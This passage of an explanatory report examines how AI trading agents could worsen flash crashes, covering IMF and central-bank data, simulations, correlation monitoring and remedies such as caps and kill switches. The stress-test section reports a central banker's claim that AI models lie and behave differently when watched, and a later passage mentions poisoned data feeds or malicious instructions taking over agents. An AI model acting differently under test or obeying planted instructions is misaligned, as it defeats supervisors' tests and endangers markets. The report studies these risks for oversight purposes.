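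Nearly everybody traded more in March 2020, and the chart doesn't compare these funds with funds that people managed. To show that AI made the fall worse, researchers would have to find that these funds sold more than similar funds without AI while prices were falling. Even then, three funds from a group worth less than a billion dollars could not have moved the market noticeably. They were also using older kinds of machine learning, since ChatGPT came out more than two years later, so we can learn little about language models from their behaviour.

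The IMF's wording became firmer between 2024 and July 2026, going from "potential" to "IMF analysis shows", though no newer measurement seems to support the change. In a later technical note, the IMF warned about volatility, opacity and reliance on the same models, according to Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets*.

### Why a small share of assets can still matter

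Funds that own little can do a lot of the trading. Suppose investors own 1,000 billion dollars of shares. AI funds hold 20 billion of this and replace their shares every month, while ordinary funds hold 980 billion and replace theirs once a year. With 252 trading days in a year, the daily sales are

AI funds: 20 × 12 / 252 ≈ 0.95 billion dollars

ordinary funds: 980 / 252 ≈ 3.89 billion dollars.

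The AI funds own 2 per cent of the shares but make about 20 per cent of the sales. If their turnover were 50 times that of the ordinary funds instead of 12 times, they would make about half of the sales.

By the same calculation, the real AI-driven ETFs would do a reassuringly small share of the trading, about 0.15 per cent, given 0.003 per cent of the assets and 50 times the turnover. The true figure must be lower, because high-frequency traders buy and sell the same shares many times a day, which adds greatly to total trading.

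Yearly averages are a poor guide to a crash, however. Suppose the AI funds in the example all react to the same alarming report by selling a tenth of their shares, worth 2 billion dollars, within ten minutes. A trading day in New York has 39 ten-minute periods, so the whole market normally sells only about 0.12 billion dollars of shares in each. The AI funds would be selling 16 times that amount. If the ordinary funds carry on as before, the AI funds' share of sales rises from 20 to 95 per cent.

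The funds' high turnover plays no part in that result. Funds that normally trade once a year would do the same damage if they sold $2 billion of shares in ten minutes. The portfolio insurers of 1987 were dangerous because so much money followed their rule, regardless of how much they traded in a normal month. High turnover shows at most that a fund has the systems to trade often. A supervisor would learn more from how much money is in funds that might respond to the same trigger, and how quickly they could sell.

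Offers to buy can also disappear when they are needed. The IMF found indirect signs of this in American share trading. High-frequency traders constantly cancel and replace their orders, but the ratio of cancelled orders to completed trades drops sharply when investors expect large price swings, which suggests that these traders are posting fewer offers. Firms told IMF staff that their AI-driven strategies follow the same rules as older algorithms, which often cut their positions or shut down when prices behave in unfamiliar ways. AI systems that normally offer to buy may therefore stop during a crash.

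Such safeguards are common. A Dutch survey of energy traders, cited by the IMF, found limits on the size of algorithms' positions in 14 of 15 cases and limits on price in 13.

So far, firms mostly use AI in the markets best able to absorb sudden orders. Firms the IMF consulted expected to use it mainly for shares and derivatives, and less for bonds and currencies. But the IMF thought generative AI could bring automated trading to corporate bonds, where each bond has its own long contract that a language model can read. That market has fewer buyers, so it would take less AI selling to cause a large fall.

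### Four meanings of AI in trading

Trading firms on Euronext, which runs the Amsterdam and Paris stock exchanges among others, told the Dutch markets regulator that they used machine learning in 80 to 100 per cent of their trading algorithms, according to the IMF's chapter. This can be true even though the AI-driven ETFs are tiny, because "AI in trading" may refer to forecasting prices, carrying out orders, reading news or deciding on trades without a person.

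#### Forecasting prices

The Euronext figure probably reflects this use more than any other. Financial firms have used machine learning and related methods for about 20 years, so this kind of AI trading already exists.

But the figure counts algorithms, not trades, and it includes algorithms that use machine learning only "implicitly". A firm with nine small machine-learning algorithms and one fixed-rule program that does most of its trading would report 90 per cent. At Sintra, Adrian said that models already drive "large shares" of trading in stocks, currencies and the most recently issued government bonds, but he gave no number and did not separate machine learning from simpler models. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much trading depends on machine-learning forecasts.

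#### Carrying out orders

Execution programs carry out trades that somebody has already decided on, usually by splitting a large order into small ones to move the price less. The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 was one of these. According to the IMF, algorithms of all kinds account for about 70 per cent of US share trading and more than half of futures trading.

These percentages give a rough upper limit for AI's share of automated trading, since many algorithms still follow fixed rules. No figure exists for how much execution uses machine learning. A better execution program could make crashes less likely by slowing down when there are few buyers, which the 2010 program did not do.

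#### Reading news

Nobody has measured how many trades follow from a language model's reading of the news, but IMF staff looked for signs of such trades in how the S&P 500 moved after the Federal Reserve released the minutes of its interest-rate meetings. The minutes are too long for a person to read in 15 seconds. Before 2017, the index's movement in the first 15 seconds was only weakly related to where it stood after 15 minutes. Since then, the early movement has more often matched the direction of the 15-minute movement.

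The staff had only 15 releases from each period. They chose 2017 because researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year, but trading firms could not have relied widely on such models until much later. Older text-reading programs could explain some of the improvement. A price that moves quickly in the right direction is also a benefit of faster reading, unlike a flash crash, in which much of the early movement is wrong and reverses.

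Surveys of firms are too broad to show how much trading AI does. The Luxembourg fund industry's association found that 97 per cent of respondents used generative AI but only 19 per cent were advanced users, according to Chronicle.lu's *ALFI Survey Finds 97% Use Generative AI, Only 19% Advanced* (2026). A company could presumably count towards the 97 per cent if it used a chatbot only to summarise reports and not to trade.

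#### Deciding on trades

Autonomous trading is the use of AI that worries Breeden and Hall most, and it seems to be the least common. In Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, EconoTimes reported. He gave no percentage, and he was speaking only of generative AI. High-frequency programs that use older machine learning already buy and sell without a person approving each order.

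Two years earlier, 27 firms and other organisations had given the IMF detailed answers. They also all expected people to stay involved for another three to five years, until at least October 2027, especially in large investment decisions. The Dutch energy survey similarly found that companies used advanced AI more often to produce a signal than to build an autonomous trader.

Exceptions include a contest in which 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrency through a language model. It shows that large numbers of agents can trade real money, but memecoin markets are very different from the markets that pension funds depend on.

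### What central banks found in 2026

European officials now describe much wider use of AI than they did two years ago. In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) said European financial companies were "in the early stages" of adopting advanced systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). By 18 November 2026, when the ECB published a special feature on the subject in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), banks and asset managers were increasingly using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

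Only portfolio management bears directly on flash crashes, and the term could cover anything from a research assistant to a fully automated fund. The feature's adoption figures are even broader, and neither measures trading. About 20 per cent of all businesses in the European Union used some form of AI in 2025, up by about 6.5 percentage points in a year. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, the share of task-related conversations in which users handed work over to the AI, instead of working through it together, rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August. The Claude.ai figures show how quickly people can move from asking for advice to delegating a task, and that change would turn a research assistant into a trading agent.

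Weistroffer (2026) also argues in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* that shared technology can expose institutions to the same risk even when they use it for different purposes. For example, a bank might use a model to judge borrowers while a fund uses the same model to choose shares. If the model wrongly rates a company as weak, the bank may refuse it a loan just as the fund sells its shares. A survey that counted lending and trading separately would not show this connection.

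In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England concluded that rapid progress in the most capable AI models had significantly increased risks to the financial system, mainly from cyberattacks and the disruption that firms might cause by hurriedly repairing their software. It also described traders who could sell together for reasons that have little to do with AI. A small number of hedge funds were using borrowed money for similar trades in several countries' government bonds, and many investors had bet on rising AI shares at the same time. Joint selling is therefore already a danger, but it is uncertain how much AI will add to it.

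The Bank's surveys suggest that autonomy is still rare. In a survey published with the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 75 per cent of firms used AI, but only 2 per cent of the uses they described involved fully autonomous decisions. In the October 2026 survey, 2 per cent of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms. Both surveys also cover finance in general, and one large trading firm could affect the market more than a hundred small insurers.

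### Have prices become more erratic?

The IMF looked at five-minute price changes in 235 American shares from 2007 to 2024 and found that sudden jumps in one share without a jump in the whole market became less frequent. This counts against the idea that the spread of automated trading had already made markets fragile, which should have made sudden jumps more common. The jumps were rarest in shares that were easy to trade, and the IMF thought algorithms might have helped by improving liquidity.

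This drop in small jumps seems to conflict with Bouveret and colleagues' finding that flash events had become more frequent. But a measure of jumps in single shares excludes, by definition, the market-wide falls Adrian warns about. Automation may also have removed many small price gaps while making rare breakdowns worse. The IMF describes that pattern in the market for US government bonds, where electronic trading greatly improved liquidity on most days but may have led to occasional extreme shortages. Fewer small jumps therefore suggest that ordinary trading has improved, but they are only weak evidence about how markets behave on the worst days.

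### What nobody counts

No regulator appears to publish the share of trading that AI decides. The available figures count funds' assets, firms, algorithms or uses of AI, and none can be converted into a share of orders. Weistroffer warns that survey results from different sources are not directly comparable, because their definitions, questions and respondents differ.

The available data probably leave out the most important traders. The IMF drew its evidence from a group of ETFs worth less than a billion dollars, because ETFs have to publish their holdings and turnover. Hedge funds publish far less. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the largest economies, wrote in November 2024 that authorities had "an even more limited view" of AI use at lightly regulated firms, as quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024). The IMF expects AI to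 push more trading towards those firms, because banks face stricter demands to explain their models.

Surveys that rely on firms' own descriptions could overstate the use of AI among funds that sell to the public and understate it among the firms that trade fastest. Digital Watch reported that the IMF's later technical note warned about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI to attract customers. A fund that advertises an AI stock-picker may mostly follow simple rules. Secretive trading firms have the opposite incentive, because describing a profitable model could help rivals copy it.

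## What central banks should monitor and what they could do

In his July post, Adrian called for supervisors to fill gaps in the data on AI trading. He also asked for stress tests suited to AI, maps of the risk that firms will trade alike, and more transparency about models. He gave each request a sentence at most and did not explain how to carry it out. Supervisors could do some of this with their existing powers, but the measures that matter most for a flash crash need information that firms guard closely.

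### A record of who uses which model

A useful record would list each large trading strategy with its model and version, the model's supplier, the data it uses, the amount of money it manages, and whether it can place orders without a person's approval. It would also list what triggers the strategy to sell, such as a volatility limit, and how quickly it can sell. Banks and fund managers could report this to their supervisors, and model suppliers could report how much of their business comes from trading firms.

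The joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is a start. Business Quarter reported that in October 2026, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy. But these percentages don't show whether two funds would sell on the same model's advice. The survey also runs only every two years, while a firm can change its model in a week. Requiring firms to report each important change would keep the record current, but it would cost them much more.

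Order data could provide some of the information that surveys miss. European rules already require trading firms' trade reports to include a code identifying the algorithm behind a decision. If firms also had to tell supervisors which model each algorithm used, supervisors could add up the trades that depended on one model on a given day.

Foreign firms and hedge funds are harder to monitor because they may not have to file any reports with the local supervisor. In her April letter to Parliament, Breeden wrote that the Bank of England meets market participants beyond its regulatory reach to learn how they use AI. These meetings can reveal a trend, but they cannot replace order records, which a supervisor would need to get from the brokers and exchanges that handle the firms' trades, or through an agreement with the firms' home authorities.

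Publishing all of this would be risky. If traders knew that funds with a tenth of the market's money would sell once volatility passed 20 per cent, they could sell just before those funds, as traders did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Confidential reports avoid that problem, but a written description may not help supervisors much if Brunnermeier is right that people could not predict an agent's behaviour even from its full decision rule. Supervisors would then learn more from testing the model. Ross and colleagues want audits of how similar models are across a whole population, as well as tests of each model, and they raise the possibility of requiring firms to disclose which model they built on.

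### Measuring correlation from a total

A supervisor can find out how alike firms' trades are without seeing any single firm's trades, because the answer lies in how much their total swings. Suppose 20 firms each divide their daily order flow by its usual size, so that each firm's figure has a standard deviation of 1. If they traded independently, their total would have a variance of 20. Suppose its standard deviation is in fact 12, which means a variance of 144. By the formula for combined order flow, the extra 124 comes from the 20 × 19 overlaps between firms, so the average correlation is

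(144 − 20) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.33.

The 20 firms together behave like 20² / 144, or about 2.8, independent ones.

Kohli proposes a way for investment platforms to produce such a total without pooling their clients' data. They would use secure aggregation, in which each participant hides its figure behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Take three platforms with flows of −4, −3 and +1. The first and second agree on the random number 50, the first and third on 20, and the second and third on 70. In each pair, one adds the number and the other subtracts it. They report

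−4 + 50 + 20 = 66

−3 − 50 + 70 = 17

1 − 20 − 70 = −89.

Each report is meaningless by itself, but the three add up to −6, which is the true total.

Even a total can reveal something about a client who trades unusually heavily. Kohli therefore limits how much any one client can count and adds random noise of a known size, so the supervisor can later correct the estimate for it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the total for the 20 firms would show a variance of about 169, and subtracting the noise's variance of 25 leaves 144. Under the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tested, the typical error in the effective number of independent investors was 0.2 per cent with 100,000 clients and 0.002 per cent with ten million. The noise matters less in a large population because correlated trades add up while the noise stays the same size. The method therefore suits savings platforms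 with many clients, but with only 20 trading firms, noise strong enough to hide any one of them would overwhelm the total.

The method also needs many observations. Its typical error after T days is about √(2/T), or 9 per cent for a year of 252 trading days but 63 per cent for a five-day panic. To measure how alike firms are under stress, a supervisor would need totals for every few minutes. Even those would give less information than the same number of independent observations, because the minutes of a crash resemble one another.

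A cluster of firms that trade alike can also be missed if central banks look only at an average. If 12 of the 20 firms traded identically and the other eight independently, the total would have a variance of 144 + 8 = 152 and the average correlation would be 0.35. That is almost the same as before, although the danger now comes from 12 firms. The map that Adrian wants would therefore need separate totals for groups of firms, such as those that use the same model or follow the same kind of volatility rule.

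Correlation may not be the best number to watch in any case. Kohli used the first half of each of the 240 random markets to forecast the largest agent-driven falls in the second half, and checked the forecasts on markets held back for the purpose. The correlation between agents' trades explained about 1 per cent of the differences between markets. The size of the swings in the agents' combined orders, relative to normal trading volume, explained 35 per cent. Kohli's own fragility index explained 56 per cent. Its formula is

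Y × v × √s / (1 − k),

where s is the size of those swings, v is the market's daily volatility, Y measures how strongly orders move prices, and k is the feedback from falling prices to further sales. Leaving out k made no difference, because feedback was weak in these markets.

Correlation does so badly because agents that trade exactly alike do little harm if they control little money. But the index had an advantage. Kohli built the simulated markets with the same rule for how orders move prices that the index is based on, so real markets would be a harder test.

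### Stress tests with several rounds

An ordinary stress test calculates each bank's losses separately, so it misses most of the damage in a flash crash, which comes from firms reacting to each other. At Sintra, Breeden said the Bank of England already had experience with multi-round simulations, in which participants learn what the others have done and respond.

A supervisor could test AI traders by sending the same alarming headline to copies of firms' systems that are disconnected from the market. It would add up their orders, calculate the new price, send that price back to the systems, and repeat these steps many times. Firms would have to supply the version they use, with its current holdings and risk limits, and repeat the test after each important change. Each test would need many runs because language models' answers vary.

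An agent that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would in the market. Answering questions after her speech, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie and behave differently when watched, according to *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*, a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Using famous crashes as tests would make this worse, since a model may remember how they ended, as Gemini seems to have done with the White House hoax.

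A simulation by Wang and Saxena illustrates what supervisors could learn. When 200 agents read an alarming headline and each sold in a single order, the simulated market crashed in about nine runs out of ten. When each agent split its sale into two orders, the market crashed in 13 to 17 per cent of runs, and with four orders it never did. Giving 200 DeepSeek agents five different investor personas instead of one reduced the share of runs that crashed to 4 per cent. With 400 agents, however, every run ended in a crash, even when the agents split their sales into two or four orders or had different personas. When 200 agents ran on a mix of three models, the market still crashed in 92 per cent of runs.

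Slower and more varied selling raised the number of agents the market could withstand, but even a market five times as deep reached its limit at 1,500 agents. That is about 1 per cent of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison overstates the present danger, because all 1,500 would have to trade the same share on one model's decisions. A supervisor would want to estimate the equivalent limit for real shares and real agents.

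### Which remedies reduced losses

Kohli tested several remedies on simulated markets, with the same clients and price movements each time. The table shows how much each remedy changed the worst five-day falls that the agents caused.

| Remedy | Change in the fall, per cent | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0 | None clear |
| Much more personal advice | +6 | Clients gain 0.4 points a year |
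| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12 | Clients lose 2.3 points a year |
| Trades spread over five days | −24 | Clients gain 0.4 points a year |
| Varied risk rules | −52 | None clear |
| Loose cap on agents' trading | −27 | Applies on 10 per cent of days |
| Tight cap on agents' trading | −59 | Applies on 54 per cent of days |
| Spread trades, varied rules and a medium cap | −63 | Cap applies on 0.7 per cent of days |

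The random noise was meant to make agents' opinions less alike, but it mostly made them trade constantly, turning over clients' portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once. When agents' combined orders exceed a set share of the market's normal volume, the cap limits them to half that share. A tight cap works well but restrains agents on most days, which would be hard to defend to their clients. A medium cap was hardly ever needed when combined with the other two remedies.

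Which remedy worked better depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying the targets reduced the fall by 65 per cent, while spreading out trades reduced it by only 19 per cent because the agents still responded to the same volatility. When every agent halved a client's shares after a large loss, spreading out trades reduced the fall by 34 per cent, and varying the rules made no clear difference. Clients with different portfolios already reach their loss limits on different days, so there was less to gain from varying the rules.

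The combination reduced the fall by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative assumptions about the market. Its effect on clients was less certain, and some may object to it. Volatility limits exist to protect savers. If a platform varies them to reduce market falls, someone still has to sell last, and some clients will get protection later than they otherwise would have.

The cap could use the same private totals that measure correlation. Kohli found that with ten million clients, the cap worked as well on noisy totals as on exact ones. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy, the noise triggered the cap by mistake on many ordinary days, and the cap reduced the fall by 24 per cent instead of 41.

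*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also recommends a limit on agents' total order flow and a kill switch for synchronised action. But it expects more protection from a variety of models than Kohli does. They differ mostly over which accident to prepare for. The paper considers a poisoned data feed or a malicious instruction that takes over every agent on one shared model, whereas in Kohli's main simulations, shared risk rules start the market-wide selling. Even where a mixture of models would make the market safer, each firm has a reason to choose the most capable one, as Ross and colleagues point out.

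### Parliament's complaint and the Bank of England's tests

In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would give financial regulators oversight of the services they provide. The inquiry mainly examined whether the regulators were doing enough about the risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

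Breeden rejected the committee's charge of "wait-and-see" and agreed that stress tests were valuable, but she did not promise the one the committee had asked for. She wrote that the Bank was preparing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, and adding AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences. Neither is designed to test whether trading systems would sell together. The simulations the Bank was developing with foreign counterparts come much closer. They would examine when AI agents herd and whether their designers could prevent it by building public policy aims into the agents' goals.

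Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but criticised the Treasury for not using its powers over critical suppliers. A Treasury minister told the committee that the government expected to designate its first critical suppliers during 2026. Designation would help mainly with outages at a shared supplier.

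In June the herding work became *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The project's one-page outline adds that the team will look for what makes agents behave alike and test ways of changing their behaviour. The project was still under way in late November, Business Quarter reported, and no results have appeared.

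The project may add little to our understanding of flash crashes, even when it finishes. Portfolio managers decide how to divide money between assets, typically over days or months. The offers to buy that disappear in a flash crash come largely from market makers, which are not among the agents the BIS describes.

In her Sintra speech, Breeden went further and asked whether markets needed something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that rules written without autonomous agents in mind would remain sufficient. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers saw a possible shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. But Breeden raised a trading halt as a subject for research, and the Bank has not proposed one since. The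 headline policy actions in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, do not include one. According to Business Quarter, the committee did want safeguards to develop as firms give their agents more authority.

### Four proposals and their costs

Suppose a false report about a bank makes 100 AI-run funds sell within a minute. With the closer monitoring Adrian proposes, a supervisor could have learned beforehand that the funds were likely to do this and pressed them to vary their rules. Monitoring would not help during that minute, but it is the cheapest of the proposals, and the others partly depend on it, since setting a sensible limit on agents' trading requires knowing how much of it there is.

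Adrian fears that a short list of approved AI suppliers could lead to conformity, and monitoring could also have that effect without any list. If a supervisor already has test results for three models, a firm that picks a fourth can expect more questions, so cautious firms will pick one of the three. The market would then be more fragile, although supervisors would have better information about it. Adrian also wants AI to support supervisors' judgement without replacing it, because relying too heavily on automated results could leave them with blind spots during a crisis.

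#### New rules for agents

A market-wide halt of the kind Breeden raised would stop the 100 funds, at least for a while. If the halt applied only to AI agents, authorities would have to know which orders came from agents, and it would also shut out agents that wanted to buy. A known threshold could have the magnet effect that probably hurt China's market in 2016. Keeping the threshold secret would not help for long if agents could work it out from past halts.

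Trading pauses may also be too weak. In one of Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, trading stopped twice per run, yet 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 12.9 per cent. Safeguards that included hard limits on the agents brought it back to 9.2 per cent. This result comes from one artificial market, but it suggests that supervisors should test both trading pauses and limits on what agents may sell.

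Building public aims into agents' goals has a different drawback. An agent that holds back from selling for the sake of the market will lose money to one that does not, so firms would accept such a goal only if their rivals had to as well. Giving every agent the same instruction about when to hold back would then make the agents more alike.

Breeden does not expect people to approve everything an agent does, but Wallstreetcn reported her saying that a human must take responsibility for the model. Such a rule would give managers a strong reason to restrain their agents. It would work better against carelessness at one firm than against many firms selling at once, because each manager could then show that their own firm's sale was reasonable.

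#### A human fallback and simpler central bank rules

Brunnermeier is less confident and thinks circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion". His conference slides link this to firms' dependence on AI. A switch is of little use if nobody can do the work once the AI is off.

He would instead divide financial markets into segments and keep one as a human fallback. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, a newsletter article, describes the fallback as a market that works as markets did at least a decade ago. When the 100 funds sold, people in that market could keep trading at prices they understood. Keeping it active on ordinary days would be difficult, because most investors would go wherever trading was cheapest, probably the market with AI. The fallback might then have few buyers when everyone suddenly needed it. Authorities would also have to police traders who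 placed orders by hand but let a chatbot make every decision.

Brunnermeier also wants central banks to replace finely tuned policies with blunt rules that work tolerably well however AI traders respond. Central banks often practice what economists call constructive ambiguity, leaving it unclear whether they would rescue a market so that nobody counts on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to work out the hidden rule behind these decisions, while people would still be guessing. He thinks a central bank should either have no hidden rule or make its choice truly random.

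However, traders behave differently when they know a rescue is coming. Suppose a central bank promises to buy a bond at 90 dollars whenever its price falls that far. Someone who buys at 92 can lose at most 2 dollars, so borrowing heavily to buy it looks safe. The promise attracts buyers as the price approaches 90, which could stop a crash early. But it also encourages traders to take large positions at the public's risk, and perhaps to sell and then deliberately push the price down to 90. Promising never to intervene doesn't solve this if nobody believes it, and Brunnermeier cites the American authorities' response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as a reason to doubt such a promise.

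Some of his other ideas would take central banks further from current practice. Saphir reported that they included speaking opaquely, intervening directly in credit markets and holding more assets. The last two go against the preferences of the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, and many of his counterparts. Opaque language could also weaken the public trust central banks have tried to build by explaining themselves.

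#### Relying on existing rules

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan replied that regulators already have tools for dealing with people whose decisions they cannot explain or fully trust. They require capital and collateral, make decision-makers share in losses, and limit a firm's size or borrowing. These tools work whether or not a supervisor knows which firms use AI. If the 100 funds had borrowed little, for example, the first fall in prices would not force them to sell again.

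These measures would not prevent the first round of selling, though, and higher collateral requirements tie up money even when markets are calm. Capital mainly keeps a bank solvent after a loss. At the November meeting that discussed AI agents, the Bank of England's committee also finished a review that will soon lower major banks' core capital requirement in normal times by about half a per cent of their risk-weighted assets, according to the meeting's record. The committee judged that the banks would still be resilient.

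Rajan agrees that the greatest danger may be AI systems that act alike, and he mentions the portfolio insurance of 1987. But he questions how alike they are. He asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, where a model can only buy, sell or hold, and different models have sold on the same headline. He has a stronger objection to Brunnermeier's plan to make AI suppliers easier to swap. The plan would spread ownership among more companies, but Rajan thinks it would make the systems' reasoning more alike, which is close to Adrian's worry about approved suppliers.

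Rajan concluded that policy changes need more experience and debate. That is a good argument against splitting up markets or rewriting the rules for rescues now, but a weaker one against collecting order totals or testing agents on a false headline, because both are ways to gain that experience before a crash.
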